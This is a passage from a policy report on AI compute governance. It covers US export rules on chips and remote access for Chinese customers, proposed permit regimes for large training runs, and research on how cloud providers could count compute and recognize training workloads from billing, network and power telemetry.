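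BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the agency never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed the control on model weights but kept some technical parts, including an exception for chip manufacturing.

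### What can be learned from an unenforced rule

Nobody can tell from this case whether company-level authorization would have worked, because operators never had to operate under the caps and BIS never had to inspect their data centers or revoke an approval. It is also unknown whether BIS could have decided complicated applications in 30 days.

The text is still useful as a draft because it shows that a regulator can write specific conditions for an operator, attach them to the company that owns the chips and offer a benefit that makes them worth accepting. BIS could do this without a new law because it already had power over exports. Because the rule relied on that power, a company that built only in the United States needed no authorization and could train any model for itself or for American customers. The conditions on authorized companies mainly addressed theft, smuggling and access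 by foreign rivals, and none required anyone to judge whether a planned model would be safe.

The rule's quick end shows the risk of creating an operator license by regulation alone. Data center companies sign leases for 15 years or more, but a new administration stopped the rule with a press release. The rule's end is weaker evidence against operator licensing in general, because the Diffusion Rule also limited how much computing power friendly countries could have, which a domestic license would not need to do.

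## The November 2026 US license requirement for data centers with Chinese customers

The document that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 also created a new license requirement. A company now needs a license from BIS to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if the company knows that the data center will give Chinese companies access to a significant amount of computing power. A foreign data center that already has its chips needs the same license before it takes on such customers. Unlike the 2024 cloud rule, SB 1047 and the Diffusion Rule, this requirement is in force.

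### Renting chips that American firms could not sell

Controls on chip shipments already applied to Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. They require a license for any recipient that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (Holland & Knight, 2026).

A Chinese company that wanted its own chips in Malaysia therefore needed a US license. But if a Malaysian company bought the chips and rented them to that Chinese company, nobody needed a license, because BIS did not regard cloud services as exports.

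Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, to use Amazon cloud servers with Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips through a Chinese intermediary, according to a 2024 tender document that Reuters found. At $2 per chip-hour, the money would have rented about ten chips for two months. The rental was apparently legal.

The allegations about Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore, involve far more chips, but no court or agency is publicly known to have confirmed any of them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect the company of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed and says some of the chips may have gone to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access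 to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a different suspicion, that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

Sending the chips to China without a license would have broken existing rules, but renting them to Chinese customers from a data center in Malaysia would generally have been allowed until November 2026, provided that Megaspeed was not itself a Chinese company. Its nationality is disputed, since Stan calls it a Singapore company and Johnson calls it a Chinese one. If its headquarters or ultimate parent were in China, its suppliers would have needed a license to send it the chips.

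### Who needs a license

BIS issued the requirement as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, as a recent executive order requires.

The license covers moving chips or changing their use, unlike the general permission to operate that Microsoft proposed in 2023. BIS requires it for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The requirement applies when the company making the transaction has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center that gives covered customers a significant volume of computing power. Covered customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo. Johnson counts more than 20 of these countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. For this purpose, China includes Hong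 Kong.

In most cases the supplier would apply for the license before shipping the chips. But if a data center takes on covered customers later, its owner or operator has to apply, even if they had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster. A data center cannot avoid the requirement by installing American chips in a foreign-made server. Many export rules exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this one does not.

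BIS will review applications case by case and can refuse them, but the rule does not ban Chinese companies from renting chips. A data center that cannot get a license must keep its covered customers below the threshold.

The rule appears to leave out data centers in the United States. BIS describes its target as "overseas data centers," and a company in Virginia that buys chips at home and rents them to a Chinese customer has not exported the chips or transferred them within a foreign country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the agency has narrowed its old position on cloud services without entirely abandoning it. The Diffusion Rule was meant to reach some of these customers by controlling exports of the finished model, but the November rule repealed that control. Shenzhen University could presumably still rent chips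 from Amazon if the servers were in the United States.

### How much computing power is significant

The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure that BIS also used in the Diffusion Rule. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 16,000, so the threshold corresponds to:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

Newer chips are faster, so fewer of them are needed to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200, for example, has a TPP of about 36,000, so around 330 of them would be enough.

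This threshold is far lower than those in other proposals. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 96 days on 40,000 H100s and about 14 years on 750. BIS chose a level at which companies can train or run advanced models, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. The threshold is also based on capacity instead of total operations, so a customer with access to 1,000 H100s for a week is above it, while one who uses 700 for a year is below it.

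Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer across them. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve covered customers from the rest.

The treatment of several small customers is less clear, because BIS's explanation sometimes refers to computing power for "an entity" and sometimes to power for "companies" from the listed countries. An operator with three unrelated Chinese customers, each using 300 H100s, would be wise to add up their usage and assume it is over the threshold.

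The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems," the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. A Chinese retailer could thus rent thousands of chips in an unlicensed Malaysian data center to recommend products, but not to train a chatbot. This exemption is the only part of the requirement that depends on what the customer computes. To rely on it, an operator would need some way to tell the two uses apart, because the same chips can do both.

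### How an operator judges a customer's nationality

Under the rule, whether a customer is covered depends on where its headquarters and ultimate parent company are, not on where it is incorporated or where its staff log in. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore covered, but a start-up that Chinese citizens founded and run in Singapore is not, if it has no parent in a listed country.

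Operators must conduct "robust due diligence," which includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the D:5 countries. This inquiry is broader than the license requirement. A Chinese investor with a 20% stake would not normally be a customer's parent, but the operator would still be expected to find out about the stake and consider whether the investor actually controls the company.

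The rule also applies to Chinese companies that get their computing power through a third party, according to Park Ji-eun's report for the Korean site iNews24 (2026). An operator that rents chips to a reseller therefore needs to know who the reseller's customers are.

As in the 2024 cloud rule, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Suppose a six-month-old Singapore company with no products asks for 2,000 H100s, and a company in Shenzhen pays the bills. No one has told the operator that the customer is Chinese, but the operator could hardly claim ignorance if it accepted the order without asking who owns the company and who will use the chips.

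In practice, the rule requires operators to know who their customers are and, under certain conditions, to refuse them service. The 2024 proposal would have made customer checks a separate requirement, with a list of facts to collect from every foreign customer. Under the November rule, an operator checks its customers to find out whether it must apply for a license.

### What happens to existing contracts

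Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to covered customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. The public can comment until 19 January, which would leave BIS only four weeks to change the rule in response before the license deadline.

An operator that keeps operating without a license will "face future export restrictions." It could lose access to new chips, but this threat does not stop it from using the ones it has. The threat would therefore be much more effective against an operator that plans to expand than against one that already has all the chips it needs.

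BIS also makes claims about whether such arrangements were lawful before November, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable." An operator that applies for a license has to disclose its Chinese customers, and might worry that doing so would admit what BIS considers an earlier violation.

### Chips for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. The requirement also covers transfers within these countries. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk" there that someone will divert the chips elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

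Chips for companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the license requirement for these five countries as long as BIS receives the required reports, which are monthly according to Stan. An American cloud company can therefore keep supplying its Malaysian data centers without a new license for each shipment, while a local competitor cannot. But the exemption covers only that requirement, so the American company still needs a license, like any other company, if it rents more than 750 H100s in Malaysia to Chinese customers.

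### An example from Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data center in Johor with 6,000 H100s. It bought them before the rule, and all its customers were Malaysian. It now receives several requests, and the table covers each request as if it were the only one.

| Customer | Chips requested | Aggregate TPP | License needed to serve the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI company | 500 H100s | 8 million | No |
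| The same subsidiary | 1,000 H100s | 16 million | Yes |
| The same subsidiary, at two linked sites | 400 H100s at each | 12.8 million | Yes |
| Norwegian start-up with no Chinese parent | 5,000 H100s | 80 million | No |

To fill the order for 1,000 chips, the Malaysian company would itself have to apply to BIS for a license, because it would be changing the use of chips it already owns. If BIS refused, the company could offer the subsidiary up to about 750 chips or turn it away. If the company had already been renting out the 1,000 chips in October 2026, it could continue but would need a license by 17 February.

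The company might then want 2,000 more H100s to serve the Norwegian start-up. Its supplier would need a license to send them to Malaysia, even though the customer is not Chinese. If the company were a subsidiary of Microsoft, the supplier could send the same chips without a license and report the shipment.

### Nationality as the trigger

The license requirement depends on the customer's nationality. A Chinese company that wants 1,000 H100s in Johor to forecast the weather triggers it, but a Norwegian or American company that wants 40,000 there to train one of the world's most capable models does not. The operator never has to ask whether a developer has tested its model for dangerous abilities or can keep it under control.

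Like AI safety researchers, BIS refers to weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. However, it is worried about military and intelligence work by particular foreign powers, and it responds by keeping computing power away from their companies. The rule would not cover a dangerous model from any other developer.

The rule is still relevant to proposals for licensing on safety grounds because it requires operators to trace who owns their customers and to withhold compute when a license is missing. A government that wanted to stop unsafe training runs could impose similar requirements, but it would need a different test for deciding whom to refuse.

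### The January rule on H200 sales and the withdrawn March draft

Ten months earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had made it easier to sell some chips directly to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, changed how the agency reviews license applications for these chips, which include Nvidia's H200. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory.

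Under the conditions in the Federal Register notice, a supplier's total shipments of a product such as the H200 to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. The supplier must also show that these exports will not take manufacturing capacity away from American orders.

Another condition makes the Chinese company that receives the chips a gatekeeper, because it must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using them remotely. The application must describe these procedures and list certain remote users. BIS thus relies on a company in China to check its own customers, although American inspectors would probably find those checks harder to verify than similar ones in Malaysia.

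Under both the January and November rules, a Chinese company may be able to use advanced American chips, but only after BIS has considered an application, so the rules are less contradictory than they may seem. Before November, such a company could avoid this review by renting the chips abroad.

A draft plan from March 2026 would have gone further by requiring licenses for chip exports worldwide, much as the Diffusion Rule did, but BIS withdrew its replacement for that rule the same month. The November rule revives part of that idea, since its requirement for data centers with Chinese customers applies in any foreign country. But a data center in Norway or Japan without such customers faces no new license requirement.

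### Two bills on cloud access

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, had not become law by early December. The November rule, now in force, relies on BIS's power over the movement and use of chips abroad. The bill would add authority over remote access, so BIS could also regulate a data center in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese company. It would also strengthen BIS's legal position if a foreign operator argued in court that accepting a new customer does not transfer any chips.

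The Cloud Security Act would rely on voluntary reporting by cloud providers. This could help a provider that has doubts about a customer and wants the government's advice, but it is unlikely to expose a provider that knows its customer is Chinese and wants to keep the business, which is the situation the November rule is meant to address.

Congress may soon act on at least some export controls. In November, lawmakers were trying to add several of them to the annual defense bill, according to Wen (2026) in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*.

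### Early reactions

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). Singapore's government responded more cautiously, saying it was studying the details (Garekar, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026).

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, and CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) cites analysts who think closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth. The government still told data centers to comply. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, expected the American rule to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centers across Southeast Asia, with Malaysia among the most affected.

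A few days before the rule came out, Malaysia said it was considering its own law to oversee data centers and their use of advanced chips. Such a law could make enforcement easier, because Malaysian officials can enter a site in Johor and demand its records, whereas American officials would normally need the operator's consent or Malaysia's help.

### Doubts about enforcement

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether the government has the capacity to enforce the rule and why it chose these five countries. The low threshold is one reason for concern. A cluster of 750 H100s has less than a thousandth of the capacity Epoch AI estimates for the Abilene site and could fit in one room of an ordinary data center. Satellite images would not reveal the cluster or who was using it. BIS would have to depend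 on operators' own checks, on informants and on the kind of document searches that uncovered the Shenzhen University case.

Customers can also disguise their nationality. A Chinese company could rent through a chain of resellers, or through a firm that it controls but doesn't formally own. The due diligence duty is meant to detect this, but an operator earns money from each customer, so it has little commercial reason to check carefully.

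The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has to enforce a rule it didn't write, which is unusual. BIS announced that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. Stan reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule is just as binding, but the officials who handle applications may have had little say over the threshold or the 90-day deadline.

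BIS can put pressure on governments as well as on operators. It plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and lists import restrictions and further license requirements among the possible consequences. That threat may give a country like Malaysia, with so much invested in data centers, a stronger reason to police them than the risk of an American inspection gives any single operator.

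## Proposals to require a permit before any large training run

Some researchers and advocacy groups want a system in which nobody could start a large training run without approval, and compute providers would have to refuse any unapproved run. No government has adopted such a system. It would be much stricter than the November 2026 rule, which makes foreign data centers limit or turn away Chinese customers they have no license to serve but doesn't restrict what other customers train.

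Three of these proposals are detailed enough to compare. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a "Compute Pause Button" that could halt training above a set size anywhere in the world. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill for Congress in April 2024, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2024) goes through clause by clause in *RTFB*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. It is meant to stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, until it can be done safely.

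| | *Toward a Global Regime* | Model bill of 2024 | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations, as an example | Registration at 10^24 operations; permits for more capable models | Approval from 10^22 operations; ban above 10^24 |
| Who gives permission | A national regulator or treaty body | A new federal agency | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| Operator's duties | Check customers, log their use and deny compute to unapproved ones | Obtain a hardware permit, check customers and prevent theft | Keep larger groups of chips in monitored facilities and admit inspectors |
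| Registration and inspection | A global chip registry, audits and surprise visits | Federal tracking of high-performance AI hardware | A search for existing chips, tracking of new ones and inspectors on site |
| Penalties | Fines, access bans or prosecution | 10 to 25 years in prison for training after a refusal | Sanctions on countries, and stronger measures if these fail |

### Chips that stop without a new license

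Under the Pause Button scheme, compute providers would verify their large customers, document what they plan to train and confirm that they follow the safety rules. Governments could link these checks to a licensing system, so that only approved customers could get enough compute for a frontier model. To show how seriously regulators can take such duties, *Toward a Global Regime* cites the $1.3 billion penalty the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly.

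The scheme would also give each chip a license for a limited number of operations. Once the chip had used these up, it would shut down or slow sharply until the operator obtained a new license from the regulator. This is called offline licensing because the operator could load the license from a physical device, without an internet connection.

If each of the start-up's 40,000 rented H100s had a budget of 2.5 × 10^20 operations, the cluster would stop after 10^25 operations, in just under ten days. The regulator could end the run just by withholding the next license.

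*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would allow officials to call on a compute provider or developer to shut down a model in an emergency. A reader on LessWrong objected that the company might be slow to act because shutting down a model would be costly for it. The reader suggested giving the regulator control of the shutdown switch and letting companies sue for damages if it was used needlessly. Under offline licensing, chips would stop unless somebody acted to keep them running, which would also avoid the problem.

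It has technical weaknesses, however. Manufacturers could add a basic version to existing chips within about a year by updating their built-in software, but a well-funded owner might tamper with it, and others might forge licenses. Tamper-resistant hardware would take several years to develop. A developer could also split a large run into pieces that each stay within the limits, so *Toward a Global Regime* recommends combining chip budgets with customer checks and audits.

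### Separate permits for the cluster and the training run

The Center for AI Policy's bill would let some large training runs begin without a permit. A developer that planned to use at least 10^24 operations would register the plan with the new agency, including the training location and any cloud services it used. It would then test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of several listed tests, the developer would have to stop training and apply for permits. Models at or near the frontier would need permits regardless of their scores.

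There would be four kinds of permit, for hardware, training, possession of a model's weights, and deployment. The hardware permit resembles an operator license, since the agency would judge how well the applicant checked its customers and protected the site against hackers and thieves. But it would cover only a specific collection of machines, so a cloud company that substantially expanded its cluster would have to apply again.

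Before training, a developer would have to predict what the model would be able to do and explain why that was safe. It would also set a maximum compute budget and describe how it would respond, up to halting the run, if the model differed from the prediction. A panel of three randomly selected officials would evaluate the application within 60 days, with help from private experts. A developer whose application was rejected could appeal to a board and then to a court.

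Training a model after being refused a permit would be a felony, but training one without applying would be a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year in jail. Mowshowitz dislikes that this gives developers who expect a refusal an incentive not to apply.

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) presents a revised bill that would base permits on independent private audits. The center admits that the bill is ambitious by congressional standards, but considers it close to the minimum that would give humanity "a reasonable shot at survival."

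### One start-up under the strictest proposal

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is the strictest of the three because it would ban the largest runs outright. Its limit of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much compute as the treaty would allow for any new model.

If the start-up asked a provider for 40,000 H100s for a training run of 10^26 operations, no authority could approve the request. The cluster would pass the treaty's limit in about 23 hours. The treaty would still let the start-up rent the chips to run an existing model for its customers. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips to check that the start-up was not training a new model.

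Suppose the start-up then reduced its plan to 5 × 10^23 operations, which would take 1,000 H100s about 19 days. The run would fall below the ban's threshold but still need approval from the coalition's authorities. It would also have to happen in a monitored facility, because the treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The November rule on Chinese customers starts at about 750 H100s.

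The authorities would allow only approved training methods, for example those on a published list. If the start-up wanted to use its own algorithm, the authorities would presumably refuse, since a new method would be evidence of the AI research that the treaty also bans. The provider would have to turn the start-up away. If the provider ran the training anyway, the inspectors at the site would have a good chance of noticing.

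The start-up might instead buy 16 chips and train a model in its own office. At the same speed, the chips would need more than six years to reach 10^24 operations, so they are unlikely to be used to break the ban. But they would pass 10^22 operations in 24 days, and the start-up would then need approval for a run that no inspector was monitoring.

### Why reporting a run might come too late

A reporting rule lets a training run go ahead, and the government may learn of it only after it has begun. Supporters of permit requirements think a government needs the power to prevent the run.

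Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, so a safe limit has to be well below the level where anyone expects trouble. They also think a dangerous model would be much harder to control after training. A government would need more invasive measures to watch the machines that might run it as well as the clusters that could train another one. If the model could do AI research, it might also find ways to train its successors with less compute, which would weaken any limit on chips.

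The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill from Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators, would let a new office in the Commerce Department prohibit a model's deployment but not its training. Data centers capable of 10^20 operations per second would have to report to the office, and cloud providers would have to check foreign customers. The office could take up to 90 days to review a finished model and could then block its deployment if the model posed a serious chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk.

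The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A developer could therefore train a powerful model and use it for its own AI research without a pre-deployment review. This is one of the situations that most worry Scher and colleagues.

Advance reports might be enough if the regulator could also order a developer to stop. The main difference from a permit rule would then be that a run would go ahead while the regulator was still deciding. Making developers wait is the better default if one mistaken run could cause irreversible harm. If most of the danger comes from releasing a model, a review before deployment could prevent it while interfering less with research.

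### Government power over research

Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the 2024 model bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint." Prior restraint means the government blocks speech or publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts rarely allow it. Mowshowitz dismisses this as the kind of thing Cato says about most regulation, but he worries about how much discretion the agency would have. Because it could consider an applicant's reputation, it could refuse a permit to a company that met every written requirement. He says an administration could use this discretion to shut out newcomers or to punish someone it disliked, such as Elon Musk.

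The bill includes some protections against favoritism. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked for a leading AI company in the previous three years, and applicants could challenge a refusal in court. These rules would guard against corruption more than political pressure, since the president would appoint the agency's head. The president could also declare an emergency for up to a year and halt all frontier AI work.

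The treaty would restrict research as well as training. Scher and colleagues concede that this is "normally a bad idea" but think a limit on compute would stop working without it. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^24 operations could match one of today's 10^26-operation runs. To keep the same level of control, the coalition would have to reduce the 16-chip limit by a factor of three every year, reaching a single chip in about two and a half years. After that, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

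The paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence agencies to find violations. The paper acknowledges that officials could abuse these powers, and suggests joint control by several countries, narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards.

Their main reply is that the alternative would be worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This will persuade people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. For those who doubt that, supporting the treaty would mean accepting surveillance of researchers to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

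### Countries that do not join

A reader of *RTFB* on LessWrong complained that the Center for AI Policy's bill seemed to assume that America was the only country with real computers. If the United States refused permits for large runs, developers elsewhere could keep training and eventually overtake it.

Scher and colleagues agree that one country cannot solve the problem. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, developers in other countries would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect most governments to follow if the two leading powers agree, partly because members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The coalition would try to keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from countries that did not join.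 If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition could impose sanctions and then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

*Toward a Global Regime* cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 countries have joined, as an encouraging precedent. Inspectors under that treaty uncovered Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later built nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence could tolerate fewer failures because, if its supporters are right about the danger, a single country that broke the rules could threaten everyone.

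Both international proposals acknowledge that governments are not ready to agree to them. Scher and colleagues would begin with information exchanges and other steps to build trust. *Toward a Global Regime* suggests voluntary customer checks and a voluntary chip registry. These first steps would amount to reporting, so countries could gain experience with them before deciding whether to require permits.

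### Permits that stop harmless work

A permit system would sometimes delay or forbid training that posed no danger. Mowshowitz supports requiring permits for dangerous models but thinks the bill's threshold of 10^24 operations is too low. He also worries that developers would need new permits for minor changes, because a training permit would cover only the features listed in the application. The bill includes a provision for cases where the agency lacks the staff to meet its 60-day deadline. For the start-up, a 60-day wait would lengthen a 96-day run by more than half.

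The bill tries to reduce the burden on developers of specialized systems, such as self-driving cars, weather forecasting and fraud detection, with an application form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz likes the idea but would base eligibility on what a system can do, because a developer's stated purpose may not reveal all its capabilities. He also criticizes the appeals process as too lenient, because a company could try several times to overturn a refusal, and he thinks the agency's first priority should be never to approve a dangerous model by mistake.

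The treaty has exceptions for specialized AI and would leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up beneficial new AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They chose a low threshold because they think setting it too high would be far worse.

Some critics of AI favor an even blunter measure, a ban on building new data centers in the United States. Leahy and Alfour, writing for ControlAI in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, reject this. They argue that a construction ban would not directly address the danger and that developers could still build dangerous AI. They want governments to prohibit superintelligence itself.

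## Whether a provider can recognize a frontier training run

A compute provider can refuse an unapproved training run only if it notices the run. Providers generally do not look at their customers' code or data, so they would have to infer what a customer is doing from other information. They can tell fairly well which customers have enough chips for a frontier run. It is harder to tell whether those customers are training a model, and researchers have tested most methods for this on single chips or small machines.

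### What providers can see without reading code

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and studied the privacy policies of large and small ones to find out what data they hold.

| Data | Do providers already collect it? | How far can they rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: names, billing addresses, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Customers can give false details |
| Billing: type and number of chips, hours used | Yes | Very hard for a customer to alter |
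| Cluster: power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | Customers can change the pattern, probably at a cost in speed |
| Individual machines: how busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Same as for cluster data |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Providers cannot usually inspect these |

Billing data are the most dependable because the provider produces them itself. Providers already collect most of the other technical data to keep their machines running well, so a monitoring duty would mainly put those data to a new use.

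Network traffic can show a provider which chips are working on the same job. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has run on a Huawei Cloud training platform since October 2024. It records which chips exchange data, when and how much, but not what the data contain. Chips communicate only with others working on the same job, so the system can group them into jobs. From one minute of traffic, it correctly picked out 19 training jobs on a cluster of 2,880 chips. Huawei built it to diagnose slow jobs, since its engineers could not see how customers had set them up. The platform was for training, so the test did not show whether the system could distinguish training from other work.

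A system like this could still help a provider that has to apply a compute threshold. If a start-up rents 40,000 chips, the provider could see whether they are all running one job or four jobs of 10,000 chips each.

### Counting operations

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has used. The basic formula is:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

A provider can estimate the compute used in a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed, and their utilization, which is the share of peak speed they actually reach. The customer's bill shows the number of chips and the time, and manufacturers publish peak speeds. The provider has to assume or measure utilization.

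Suppose a customer wants to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, or 7.776 × 10^6 seconds, at 34% utilization. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so each chip would contribute:

9.9 × 10^14 × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations

Dividing 10^26 by this figure gives about 38,000 chips. Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 for the same period and utilization. They do not state the peak speed they used, but their estimate implies about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second, or 64% of the 16-bit peak.

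| Assumed peak speed of an H100 (operations per second) | Utilization | Chips needed for 10^26 operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^14 (implied by Heim and colleagues) | 34% | 60,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^14 (16-bit) | 34% | 38,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^14 (16-bit) | 50% | 26,000 |
| 2 × 10^15 (8-bit) | 34% | 19,000 |

As with the thresholds for large clusters, the result depends on the number format, which the bill does not show. A threshold set in operations is therefore less exact than it looks. Regulators could reduce the problem by telling providers which peak speed and utilization to assume.

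A provider can estimate how much compute a customer uses from the hardware the customer has rented, which gives what Heim and colleagues call the theoretical compute budget. It can also make an empirical estimate by measuring what the chips do, for example by reading the counters that record how many instructions each chip has carried out. Both methods estimate the customer's total use, which is only an upper limit for any single training run.

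A provider can rule out most customers by calculating the most operations their rented chips could have performed. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a year and runs them constantly at full 8-bit speed performs about 6 × 10^25 operations. The provider can conclude that this company did not reach 10^26 operations on those chips, even without knowing what it was computing.

The limit is less informative about customers who split their work among several providers, so Heim and colleagues want providers to consider the rate of use as well as the total. A customer with 38,000 H100s deserves attention even if it leaves after a month with its total use still well below the threshold.

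Electricity use is a poor substitute for these data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that inspectors could estimate the number of operations from a site's energy use. But the energy each operation takes depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and the values being multiplied. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested Nvidia's A100 chip in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and found that in the worst case a power meter alone could not rule out undeclared operations equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure fell to about 6% under the most favorable conditions, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work. Energy data may therefore help to check an operator's account of its work, but they cannot replace it.

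### Telling training from other work

A customer with 40,000 chips might be training a model or running a finished one for millions of people (inference). Identifying which type of work a customer is doing is called workload classification.

Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips, which stay busy at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns. They also expect little traffic with the outside world, whereas a chatbot constantly receives questions and sends answers. A provider could write rules based on these features or train a classifier, a program that learns categories from labeled examples.

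Heim and colleagues cite a 95% accuracy rate on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster, as evidence that classifiers can work. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released labeled data on 3,430 jobs from ten families of AI models, including readings such as each chip's temperature and power draw. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) then built the classifiers that reached 95% in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*.

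This result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because every labeled job was a training job. The classifiers were trained to tell one kind of model from another, such as an image model from a language model, but not to tell training from inference. The conditions were also unlike those in a commercial cloud, since the researchers ran the jobs themselves and the relevant part of the cluster had only 448 chips, of an older type. One of Tang and colleagues' classifiers was right 93% of the time when given a minute from the middle of a job but only 82% when given the first minute, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data.

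Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, recognizing 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the other work as training.

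The largest machine in that study had eight chips. Larger training runs might be easier to recognize, since the classifier caught nearly all the training that used several chips at once. But a frontier cluster has thousands of times as many chips, and no public study has tested a classifier on a cluster that large.

### Measurements from outside the chip

A cloud company can usually trust its own readings about a customer, because the customer does not control the underlying machine. A regulator checking a captive provider has less reason to trust the readings, because the provider controls the software that reports them and could falsify them unless the chips have tamper-resistant hardware.

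Some researchers have therefore tried to recognize training with the inspector's own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and measured the current. From five-second recordings, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that their classifier had not been trained on. Training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the model's weights, which does not happen during inference.

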